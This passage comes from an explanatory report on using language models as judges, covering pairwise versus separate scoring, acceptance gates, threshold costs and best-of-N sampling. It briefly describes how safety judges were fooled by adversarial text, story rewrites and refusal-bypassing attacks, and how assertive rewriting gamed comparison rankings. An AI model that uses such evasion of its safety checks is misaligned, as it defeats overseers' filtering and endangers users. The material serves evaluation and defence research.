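A second experiment addresses both objections. Tripathi and colleagues adapted 400 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark with formatting rules that a program can check, such as answering a question about taxes in exactly three paragraphs with certain keywords. When both responses obeyed every rule and differed only in style, the correct result was a tie. Separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of these cases. Comparisons tied in 2% to 7%, although the prompt offered a tie and told the judge to assess only the format. When one response broke a rule or two but sounded more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate. Separate scores remained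 about as accurate as before, so they reflected whether the responses followed the rules.

Showing the judge a longer list doesn't solve the problem, because how it orders two responses can depend on what else is in the list. When Llama 3 models ranked three responses at a time, replacing the third with a different one reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

Both studies used judges that are weak by the standards of late 2026, and Tripathi and colleagues did not test judges that reason before answering. Jeong and colleagues found that the advantage of separate scoring on adversarial pairs shrinks steadily as the judge gets better at the task, from 16.3 points for the worst judge to 1.9 for the best. A current model might show no gap on those pairs. The danger probably remains whenever the judge can't tell which answer is right, because it then has to rely mostly on style.

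### Good rankings of models from bad choices between answers

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) found that leaderboards built on judges' comparisons are mostly not badly wrong, even though judges are easily distracted. They took five benchmarks with known answers, removed the options from multiple-choice questions, and collected free-form answers from 10 to 27 models per benchmark. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, read pairs of answers without the answer key and picked the one it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the models' true accuracies.

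When the judge compared answers, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order on four of the five benchmarks. The figure was 20% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, but the judge was the worst of the models there and got just 4.9% of the questions right. When the same judge marked each SimpleQA answer as correct or incorrect on its own, 38.2% of model pairs were in the wrong order. Comparison therefore did better than separate verdicts on SimpleQA, the reverse of what Jeong and colleagues and Tripathi and colleagues found. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the two formats did about equally well, and with the much stronger o3 as judge, separate verdicts did slightly better.

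These results fit together once the ranking of models is kept apart from the choice between two answers. Suppose model X answers a share *p*ₓ of questions correctly and model Y a share *p*ᵧ. When exactly one of the two answers is right, the judge picks it with probability *a*. When both are right or both are wrong, it picks at random. Then

P(X's answer wins) = ½ + (*a* − ½)(*p*ₓ − *p*ᵧ).

The better model wins more than half of the comparisons whenever *a* is above ½, so with enough questions, even a very poor judge will put the models in the right order.

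Take an invented case in which X gets 70% of questions right, Y gets 60%, their errors are independent, and *a* is 75%:

| Who is right | Share of questions | Chance that the judge picks X | Questions where the judge picks a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 42% | 50% | 0% |
| Only X | 28% | 75% | 7% |
| Only Y | 18% | 25% | 4.5% |
| Neither | 12% | 50% | 12% |

X wins 52.5% of the comparisons, so it finishes ahead about 94% of the time over 1,000 questions and almost always over 5,000. The judge picks a wrong answer to 23.5% of the questions. In roughly half of those cases both answers are wrong, and in the rest the judge chooses a wrong answer over a right one. These mistakes average out on a leaderboard, but the patient asking about ibuprofen sees only one answer, which may be wrong.

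The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes don't systematically favour either model. If Y's style led the judge to pick Y even 55% of the time when both answers were right or both were wrong, X would win only 49.8% of comparisons and wrongly rank below Y. Almost 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons were between two right or two wrong answers, so style could have distorted the rankings substantially. But the rankings barely changed when they adjusted the scores for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family.

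Part of the explanation is that bad presentation and bad answers went together in Remeli and Hardt's data. Some models keep going after the final answer and repeat themselves, which they call echo. When two answers were both right or both wrong, adding repeated text to one of them cut the chance that the o3 judge chose it from 65% to 29%. When only one answer was right, the repetition had no clear effect. Less accurate models echo more, so even a judge going by appearance tends to pick the better model.

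This is good news for leaderboards, but Remeli and Hardt didn't test what happens when a developer optimizes a model to win comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues ran a small test of this by rewriting the answers of three low-ranked models in a more assertive tone. The models rose considerably in the ranking based on comparisons and much less in the one based on scores.

This result is much less useful to someone choosing among ten drafts from one model, because the drafts share that model's habits and neatness may be a poor guide to which of them is right. The echo experiment also shows that presentation decides the choice when every draft is wrong. A similar problem arises in ranking whole models, where the best-ranked model may only be the least bad. Remeli and Hardt point out that Bradley–Terry scores cannot reveal this "collective incompetence".

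### When merit is hard to check

The benchmarks in *Correct Looks Better* all have answer keys, but much of the writing that people want models to judge has none. Two studies show how a judge can make mistakes on such writing.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three language models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. For the written part, each model had to draft a judgment in a fictional case. The models had the same time limit as human candidates but, unlike them, could search the law and past rulings. The official examining committee marked the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis of the case.

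| Author of the judgment | Committee, total of 100 | GPT-4o, total of 100 | Committee, use of law (of 30) | GPT-4o, use of law (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, and the committee found errors serious enough to disqualify all three. Claude 4 Sonnet cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4.1 built its reasoning around a legal problem that wasn't in the case. The committee gave those two models 7 out of 10 for language and style, and GPT-4o gave them 8, so the committee and GPT-4o disagreed almost entirely about substance. The committee members admitted that the judgments had at first looked sound to them too. They warned that a lawyer without their experience could rely on such a text and lose a case.

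GPT-4o marked each judgment separately, so separate scoring does not eliminate a preference for polished writing. A reference answer should make marking far easier, but GPT-4o's prompt did not include the correct analysis. The exam also clearly illustrates the least-bad problem. Ranking by the committee's marks selects GPT-4.1's judgment, and ranking by GPT-4o's marks selects Claude's, but both are fails. Three texts and one outdated judge model are too few to estimate how often this happens, though the gap between the committee's mark of 8 and GPT-4o's mark of 85 for the same text is hard to attribute to noise.

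*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested up-to-date models as judges, and they also did badly. The judges had to say which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

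The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, and the worst on about 41%. With so few pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 reached 60% only at maximum reasoning effort and scored 48% at low effort. Scoring the proposals one at a time gave 58%, almost the same as comparing pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks of agentic tasks.

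Baig and colleagues estimated that people agreed with the labels 77% of the time. Researchers had often not scored both proposals in a pair, so they compared one score for each proposal, taken from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the label. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures are for the clearest cases; before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time.

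The labels also reflect the researchers' taste, since nobody carried out the research to see which proposal was better. The researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, six minutes each, plus an hour of discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong forum objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had the resources to form a considered opinion. The objection is fair and weakens the claim that the models are bad at judging research, but it does less to explain why people under the same pressure reached 77%.

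Fable 5 was less accurate when both proposals answered the same prompt, as they do when a judge selects among candidate responses. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Given its 60% overall, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 same-prompt pairs. Baig and colleagues attribute this to the prompt. In 42% of same-prompt cases, the judges' stated reasons were based on how well a proposal answered the prompt, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, and answering the prompt is desirable in most applications, but the result shows that a judge can reward it even when told not to.

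### When the winner is harmful

Favoring the output that follows the instruction is worrying when the request itself is dangerous. Suppose a patient asks for a schedule for taking warfarin and ibuprofen together. If one draft supplies the schedule and another declines, only the first follows the instruction. For the adversarial pairs, Jeong and colleagues told their judges to prioritize outputs that accurately follow the instruction, because such guidance generally makes verdicts more accurate. A designer who copies that guidance into a medical service is instructing the judge to prefer the draft with the schedule.

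Research on comparison and scoring offers little direct evidence that judges prefer the more harmful of two answers. Jeong and colleagues measured whether responses followed instructions, Remeli and Hardt measured whether answers were correct, and Tripathi and colleagues measured how verdicts respond to tone. None measured how often a judge picks the more harmful answer. The closest figure comes from rewriting the losing answer to be more polite, accommodating and supportive, which reversed between 32% and 37.5% of comparisons, depending on the judge. An answer that gives a patient permission to do something dangerous is likely to sound accommodating, but applying those percentages to harmful advice would be a guess.

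No experiment is needed to show that a ranking can put a harmful reply first when every candidate is harmful. The problem can start in training, before anyone uses the judge. Reward models usually learn from pairs in which a person chose one reply and rejected the other, and the training loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose both replies tell a patient to take ibuprofen, and the annotator chooses the one that adds "with food". Even if the annotator thought both replies were dangerous, the loss doesn't include that judgment, so the reward model learns only that adding "with food" is better than leaving it out.

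How the reward model scores a reply that says no depends on the rest of the training data. If annotators also compared such replies with bad advice on similar questions, the model can learn to rank the "no" first. If they never saw such a reply, the model has to extrapolate from other prompts. A detailed and considerate "yes, with food" may well outscore a curt "no", since detail and consideration won on those prompts.

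The next stage of training can make matters worse. If the developer fine-tunes a model to imitate the chosen replies, "yes, with food" is treated as a model answer, just as a good reply would be. Direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. That makes the worse advice relatively rarer, but it gives no signal towards refusing, because neither reply was a refusal. Training can also make a model more persuasive without making it more correct, as happened with human feedback in earlier work that Tripathi and colleagues cite.

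Letting annotators reject both replies, as Rho and Lee proposed, could prevent some of this. For a finished judge, the medical service can measure the two failures separately. To measure the preference for polish, its doctors could pair short, safe drafts with long, confident, dangerous ones and count how often the judge prefers the dangerous one. For the least-bad problem, they would need sets in which every draft is dangerous. A ranking fails on all of those sets because it always puts some draft first, so the only useful test is whether the judge rejects each draft when shown it alone.

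## Accepting or rejecting one output at a time

The medical service needs a filter that accepts or rejects each draft, so that dangerous ones don't reach patients. In one of the most thorough tests of such a filter, researchers in 2022 tried to keep injuries out of machine-written stories.

### A filter for injuries in fiction

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe a system designed to continue fan fiction without injuring any characters. They used injuries as a simple stand-in for failures that must never happen. A language model read three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A smaller model, trained on 166,210 human-labelled examples, then estimated the probability that the new sentence described or implied an injury. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, stopping after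 100 attempts.

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the strictest threshold that left the writing about as good as before. They asked contractors to compare pairs of unfiltered continuations, then used the votes to work out, for any threshold, how often a filtered sentence would be preferred to an unfiltered one. A rate of 50% would mean that the filter did not reduce quality. They chose the strictest threshold at which they were confident the rate would stay above 48%. At that setting, the filter discarded every sentence it gave more than about a 1 in 500 chance of containing an injury.

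The filter reduced the share of continuations containing an injury from 2.4% to an estimated 0.003%. It accepted only 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences in the test set, but it also rejected 25.5% of the harmless ones. Readers still preferred the filtered text over the unfiltered text 49.3% of the time. Rejecting a quarter of the harmless sentences did little damage because the system could generate another continuation, and a story can continue in many ways. Ziegler and colleagues caution that such strict thresholds may not work as well for other kinds of open-ended writing.

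The filter was much weaker against text written to fool it. Ziegler and colleagues trained it on thousands of such examples, which doubled the time contractors using a software tool needed to find a new one, from 13 to 26 minutes. The extra training made no measurable difference to errors on ordinary text. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* later described an example that took about 40 minutes to find, a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The filter put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to accept the sentence. Redwood Research also wrote that its first announcement of the project had been too positive.

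Safety papers often treat "harmful" as the positive class, because they are trying to detect harm. The paper therefore reports the 2 misses in 2,447 as a false negative rate, which this report calls a false acceptance rate.

| What the gate does | Name if "acceptable" is positive | Name if "harmful" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts an acceptable draft | True positive | True negative |
| Rejects an acceptable draft | False negative | False positive |
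| Accepts an unacceptable draft | False positive | False negative |
| Rejects an unacceptable draft | True negative | True positive |

### Writing the criterion and labelling a sample

To build its own gate, the medical service has to write an acceptance criterion, get a verdict or score from the judge for each draft, and have doctors label a sample of the drafts so it can count the judge's errors.

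A criterion such as "safe" leaves too much to the judge's interpretation. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges decided whether GPT-4o-mini's responses were safe. For responses to 300 requests for financial and other regulated advice, or for automated decisions such as whom to hire, the judges agreed on 74% of verdicts. But Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two raters, was −0.04, no better than chance. For responses to 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, agreement was 92% and alpha was 0.60.

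Most of the disagreement about advice probably comes from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. The other judges accepted most of them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no correct labels, so they measured consistency rather than accuracy, and Haiku may have applied a different definition of "safe".

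The judges agreed more about what was in the text, such as whether a response explained its decision, and were worse at detecting what was missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted an English response that lacked a needed disclaimer, but called the Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked one. The medical service would therefore do better to ask whether a draft recommends a drug that interacts dangerously with one the patient already takes, and whether it omits a warning the patient needs.

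The doctors should label drafts without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the sample must include drafts the judge rejected. If they read only accepted drafts, they can measure precision but neither of the acceptance rates.

Error rates estimated from small samples are uncertain. In the invented example of 100 drafts, the false acceptance rate of 20% at a threshold of 7 has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 32%, and the rate of 5% at a threshold of 9 has an interval of about 2% to 14%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 100 drafts answer only ten questions, and drafts that answer the same question tend to share faults. If a gate accepts none of *n* unacceptable drafts, the upper limit of the interval is about 3/*n*. To show that the false acceptance rate is below 1%, the doctors would need about 300 independent unacceptable drafts, and the gate would have to reject all of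 them.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

To choose a threshold, the service needs to know both error rates and decide how bad the two errors are relative to each other. Suppose that rejecting an acceptable draft carries a penalty of 1, because a clinician has to answer a question that the draft would have answered well, and that sending an unacceptable draft carries a penalty of *c*. The table applies three values of *c* to the 40 acceptable and 60 unacceptable drafts.

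| Rule | Acceptable drafts rejected | Unacceptable drafts accepted | Total cost, *c* = 1 | Total cost, *c* = 5 | Total cost, *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 60 | 60 | 300 | 600 |
| Threshold 5 | 2 | 30 | 32 | 152 | 302 |
| Threshold 7 | 8 | 12 | **20** | 68 | 128 |
| Threshold 9 | 20 | 3 | 23 | **35** | 50 |
| Reject everything | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | **40** |

If a bad answer and an unnecessary referral are equally bad, the best threshold is 7. If a bad answer is five times as bad, the best threshold is 9. If it is ten times as bad, the service should send every question to a clinician, because this judge isn't accurate enough to be worth using. Referring every question becomes the best choice once *c* passes 20/3, or about 6.7. A real service might well set *c* far higher than that for a dangerous dose.

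In general, if a share π of drafts is acceptable, the gate's true acceptance rate is *T* and its false acceptance rate is *F*, then

expected cost per draft = π(1 − *T*) + (1 − π)*Fc*.

The best threshold therefore depends on how many drafts are good. If only 10 in 100 were acceptable and the gate's rates stayed the same, a threshold of 9 with *c* = 5 would give a weighted error total of 5 + 4.5 × 5 = 27.5, compared with 10 for rejecting everything. A service that starts receiving harder questions may need a stricter gate even if the judge hasn't changed.

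The service has to work from labelled counts because judges' scores have no fixed meaning as probabilities. If a score were a reliable probability *q* that the draft is acceptable, accepting the draft would be worthwhile whenever *q* > (1 − *q*)*c*, that is, whenever *q* > *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 5, the threshold would be 83%.

These sums treat each rejection as final. A rejection costs less if the service can draw another draft, as Ziegler and colleagues' system did.

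### Judges that accept almost everything

A judge may be so lenient that its approval means very little. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to write feedback for high-school students on 366 incorrect Python programs. Each model then marked the comments from all 14 models, including its own, as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments, but they also accepted more than 75% of the invalid ones.

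Such a judge can still look accurate, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. The table shows accuracy and precision at that share of invalid comments for a judge with rates of 96% and 75%, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught more of the invalid comments than any other model.

| Judge | Valid comments accepted | Invalid comments accepted | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
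| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Lenient judge | 96% | 75% | 90.7% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 46.5% | 81.5% | 95.7% |

An accuracy of 91% is lower than a program would get by accepting every comment. Accuracy also ranks the three models in the wrong order for catching mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more than half of the invalid comments but has the lowest accuracy. A designer should therefore ask for the acceptance rates for both valid and invalid comments.

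Jain and colleagues tried to offset the leniency by letting a minority of judges overrule the rest. A majority vote of all 14 models recognised only 19.2% of invalid comments. When four "invalid" votes were enough to reject a comment, the figure rose to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of valid comments. If a single "invalid" vote were enough, the panel would reject about three-quarters of the invalid comments, but it could also reject as many as 42% of the valid ones. No veto could catch the remaining quarter, because all 14 models accepted them.

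The veto looks much better on Jain and colleagues' main measure, which is how closely the judges' verdicts reproduce the share of a model's comments that are valid. Its estimates of that share were off by at most 2.8 percentage points, mostly because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. With 7.5% of comments invalid, the panel would wrongly accept 5.2% of all comments and wrongly reject 4.2%, so its pass rate would be only one point too high. If it were used to filter comments, students would still see more than two-thirds of the invalid ones.

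About 9.7% of the individual verdicts were unusable, often because the judge had misquoted the comment it was judging or left out part of the required format. A designer has to decide in advance what happens to a draft when the verdict is unusable, and for medical advice the sensible default is to reject the draft. The study tested models that are now old on only one kind of task, so the 25% figure shouldn't be applied to current judges on other tasks.

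### Safety gates outside their test conditions

Error rates can also change when the drafts change, even if the judge, prompt and threshold stay the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open models built to detect harmful outputs, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses. They then had another language model rewrite the responses in different styles. People who labelled the rewritten versions almost always gave them the same labels as the originals. The table shows the results for responses rewritten as stories.

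| Judge | Harmful accepted, original (of 50) | Harmful accepted, story (of 50) | Harmless rejected, original (of 50) | Harmless rejected, story (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The HarmBench judge's false acceptance rate rose from 12% to 36%, or from 6 to 18 of 50 responses, which is hard to attribute to chance. Three of the four judges became more lenient towards both harmful and harmless text, so the story style acted partly like a looser threshold. A stricter threshold for stories might undo only some of this, since each of the three made more new errors than it avoided. Rewriting the responses as bullet points slightly improved all four judges. With 50 examples in each group, a change of one or two responses is too small to be meaningful.

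Deliberate attacks did more damage. Eiras and colleagues left the harmful content in the responses and added text meant to mislead the judge. WildGuard, which had been the most accurate of the four judges, accepted all 50 harmful responses under two of the three attacks.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports accuracy close to chance for four safety judges, two of which Eiras and colleagues had also tested. The responses came from open models under attacks that altered requests to get past the models' refusals, and people labelled 6,642 of them. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. For one judge on one model's responses, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a judge this close to it can't be made reliable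 by changing its threshold.

This result is narrower than the title suggests. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and they found 5,205 of them, or 78%, to be harmless (the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round). This selection removed the plain refusals that almost any judge would get right and kept the cases most likely to confuse one. The study also can't estimate how often harmful responses pass unnoticed. It supports only the conclusion that these judges add little once a similar judge has flagged a response, which matters to a designer who plans to use one as a second check.

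### Gates that reject too much

Most of those flagged responses were harmless, and rejecting harmless text has a downside too. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured this downside with Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes/no question written by the developer. Their gate screened users' requests to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in one version also screened the model's answers. The test set had 720 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, such as "What is suicide?"

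| Set-up | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Single gate, threshold 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered gate | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Single gate, threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |

The tiered gate blocked requests with a harm score of 0.90 or more and let those below 0.30 through. For anything in between, the language model wrote an answer and Jev judged that answer. The question about suicide scored 0.59, but its answer scored only 0.03, so the gate let it through. Overall, though, judging the answers achieved little. It blocked 13 of them, and a manual check found that 6 were safe.

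The table also shows why it is unfair to compare two gates at arbitrary thresholds. The single gate answers fewer harmful requests than the tiered gate when both have the same refusal rate, although the tiered gate seems like a good compromise before the rates are matched. Cognetti and Krishnamachari then tuned the tiers as well, which reduced the share of harmful requests answered to 3.9%, but the advantage disappeared on requests they had held back from the tuning. Thresholds chosen to refuse at most 10% of harmless requests also refused 14% of the harmless requests in the held-back set. That set had only about 100 harmless requests, so the difference could be due to chance, but a threshold usually performs better on the data used to choose it.

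These rates overstate how often harmless requests would be refused in ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests in the test were chosen to look alarming. Requests to a medical service may resemble the test more than most traffic does, because patients have good reasons to ask about overdoses and self-harm.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to write programs that check whether another agent has completed a task. These programs are not prompted judges, but they also accept or reject each solution, and they erred in the opposite direction from Jain and colleagues' judges by rejecting too many valid solutions. Across 19 models, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones.

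Programs that rejected everything accounted for 88% to 96% of the false rejections in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed. In a separate batch of 222 programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6-astra, about a third accepted nothing. An average true acceptance rate of 67% can therefore come from a mix of programs that work well and programs that reject everything.

In one banking task, the agent wrote a checker with a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless look-up that the task allowed, so the checker rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent had submitted the checker without ever seeing it accept a complete correct solution. Testing only on bad outputs can't reveal this fault, because a checker that rejects everything also rejects every bad output. Before using a checker, a designer should also test it on several good answers that differ in ways the criterion allows.

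### Correcting a reported pass rate

A developer often wants to know what share of a system's outputs is acceptable, and the share that the gate accepts is a biased answer. If the gate's error rates are known, the bias is easy to remove. The gate's pass rate *A* consists of good drafts rightly accepted and bad drafts wrongly accepted:

*A* = π*T* + (1 − π)*F*, so π = (*A* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*).

At a threshold of 7, the medical service's gate has *T* = 80% and *F* = 20%. If it accepts 35% of next month's drafts, the estimated share of acceptable drafts is (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 25%.

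The formula works badly for a lenient judge. With *T* = 96% and *F* = 75%, the denominator is only 0.21, so an error of one point in the pass rate becomes an error of almost five points in the estimate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the share of responses flagged as harmful by the precision of the flags. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses the judge missed.

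Jain and colleagues applied the same equation to all their models and judges at once. They had 196 pass rates, one for each of 14 judges on each of 14 models, and 42 unknowns, made up of each model's share of valid comments and each judge's two error rates. They used regression to fit the unknowns to the pass rates, with a penalty for departing from the human labels. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one model's comments, the method matched the four-vote veto, and with labels for five models it was off by 1.2 points. Jain and colleagues call this a twofold improvement on the veto's 2.8 points, but the comparison seems generous, because 1.2 is an average error and 2.8 is the largest of six. The 1.2 is an average because fitting used five of the six labelled models, which left only one to test each time.

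All these corrections assume that the judge's error rates stay the same on new text, which was not true of the judges that Eiras and colleagues tested. A safer method is to have people label a small random sample of the new outputs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average over all the outputs and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels (human minus judge) on the sample.

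Suppose the judge accepts 350 of 1,000 new drafts. Doctors label a random 100 of these and find that the judge wrongly accepted 15 and wrongly rejected 5. Its acceptance rate in the sample was therefore 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate of the share of acceptable drafts is 35% − 10% = 25%. The margin of error is about ±9 points, no better than the doctors' 100 labels would give without the judge. Refined versions of the method give the judge less weight when it is unreliable, which would reduce the margin here to about ±7 points.

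The judge therefore saves few labels unless its scores correlate well with human scores. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worthwhile if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In this example, the squared correlation is about 0.3. Arawjo's software does not make the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with human raters and then run significance tests on its raw scores. In Arawjo's simulations with numeric scores, the risk of finding a nonexistent difference was highest, on many measures of agreement, when agreement was "almost perfect". This is plausibly because, when a judge has little random error, even a slight bias, such as favoring longer answers, is enough to produce a statistically significant difference.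 In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant result that was entirely false.

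## Best-of-N and first-accepted sampling: the mathematics

Once the medical service knows its gate's error rates, it can calculate what patients will receive if it keeps drafting answers until the gate accepts one. If it also knows how the judge's scores differ between good and bad drafts, it can do the same for best-of-N.

### Drawing until the gate accepts

Let *p* be the chance that a draft is correct, *t* the gate's true acceptance rate and *f* its false acceptance rate (π, *T* and *F* in the cost formula). The chance that a draft is correct and the gate accepts it is

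*a* = *tp*.

The gate also accepts some incorrect drafts, so the chance that it accepts any given draft is

*s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose the service draws at most N drafts, sends the first one that the gate accepts, and refers the question to a clinician if the gate rejects them all. For a correct answer to come from the *k*th draft, the gate must reject the first *k* − 1 drafts and then accept a correct one, which has probability (1 − *s*)^(*k*−1) × *a*. Adding these probabilities for *k* = 1 to N gives

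P(correct output) = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^N).

The factor in brackets is the chance that the gate accepts at least one draft. The other factor, *a*/*s*, is the gate's precision, the chance that an accepted draft is correct. The table applies the formula to a gate with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, first on fairly hard questions and then on very hard ones.

| | *p* = 0.2, N = 5 | *p* = 0.02, N = 20 |
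|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| *s* | 0.26 | 0.116 |
| Precision, *a*/*s* | 69% | 16% |
| Coverage | 67% | 33% |
| Correct output | 54% | 14% |
| Wrong output | 24% | 77% |
| No output | 22% | 8.5% |
| Average number of drafts | 3.0 | 7.9 |

The gate is equally good in both columns, but incorrect drafts outnumber correct ones by 49 to 1 on the very hard questions, so it accepts more than five incorrect drafts for every correct one. On these questions, the service sends a correct answer seven times as often as it would if it sent the first draft unchecked, but sends a wrong answer to three-quarters of its patients.

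Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the formula also holds for a system that draws all N drafts and then picks one at random from those the gate accepts. This is equivalent to shuffling the drafts and taking the first accepted one, so a service that plans to pick at random can instead stop at the first accepted draft and lose nothing. In Iyengar's simulations on competitive programming problems, stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the budget. The saving is smaller than in the table because most of those problems were never solved by any model, so the system usually used the whole budget.

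### The precision ceiling

As N grows, (1 − *s*)^N shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches *a*/*s*. Extra drafts make it more likely that the gate accepts something, but they don't make an accepted draft any more likely to be correct. Writing the precision as odds shows what determines the ceiling:

odds that an accepted draft is correct = (*t*/*f*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The gate in the table multiplies the odds by nine. At *p* = 0.2, it turns odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4, or 69%. At *p* = 0.02, it turns odds of 1 to 49 into 9 to 49, or 16%. To raise the 16% ceiling to 90% without changing *t*, the service would need a false acceptance rate of about 0.2%.

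The ceiling depends on *t* and *f* only through the ratio *t*/*f*. A stricter gate with *t* = 0.45 and *f* = 0.05 has the same ceiling as the one in the table but takes twice as many drafts to reach it. If *f* is zero, as with a sound proof checker, the ceiling is 100% even for a gate that rejects most correct drafts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used this ceiling to argue against expecting a weak model to match a strong one by trying more often. A model that is right on 75% of first attempts would stay ahead of the weaker model in the first column of the table, however many drafts the weaker model produced.

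A trial with few drafts can hide how much a gate's false acceptances would reduce the success rate with many drafts. Iyengar shows that the reduction is at most *N*f*(1 − *p*), compared with a gate that has the same *t* but never accepts an incorrect draft. With *f* = 0.1% and ten drafts, the loss is at most one percentage point, so the gate looks almost perfect. With a thousand drafts, the bound no longer guarantees anything.

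Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive a result that gives the benefit of the gate directly. With no cap on the number of drafts, its gain over sending the first draft unchecked is

*a*/*s* − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*)/*s*.

A gate that accepts good and bad drafts at the same rate therefore does not improve quality, however strict it is. Jain and colleagues' lenient judges would improve it only slightly.

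As with coverage, using an average *p* in these formulas gives results that are too optimistic when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the service's questions have *p* = 0.38 and half have *p* = 0.02. The average is still 0.2, but five drafts now yield a correct output for 43% of questions instead of 54%, and the ceiling falls from 69% to 50%.

When some questions are easy and others hard, a late acceptance is also less trustworthy than an early one, because a question is more likely to be hard if the gate has already rejected several drafts. If the gate accepts the first draft, that draft has a 69% chance of being correct. The chance falls to 44% if the first acceptance comes at the fifth draft and to 22% if it comes at the tenth. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same pattern for maths problems that need many attempts before an answer passes.

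There can therefore be an optimal number of drafts even if drafts cost nothing. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, and a referral counts as zero, the service should keep drafting only while an answer accepted on the next draft is more likely to be right than wrong. In this example it should stop after four drafts, because a first acceptance has a 51% chance of being correct at the fourth draft and 44% at the fifth. Stroebl and colleagues found such optimal limits in coding tests, often below ten attempts. If every question had the same *p*, there would be no such limit, because an answer accepted on the twentieth draft would be as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first.

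The formulas also assume that drafts for a given question are independent. If a model writes the same wrong answer twenty times and the gate accepts it once, the gate will probably accept it again, so twenty drafts are little better than one.

### Returning the top-scored candidate

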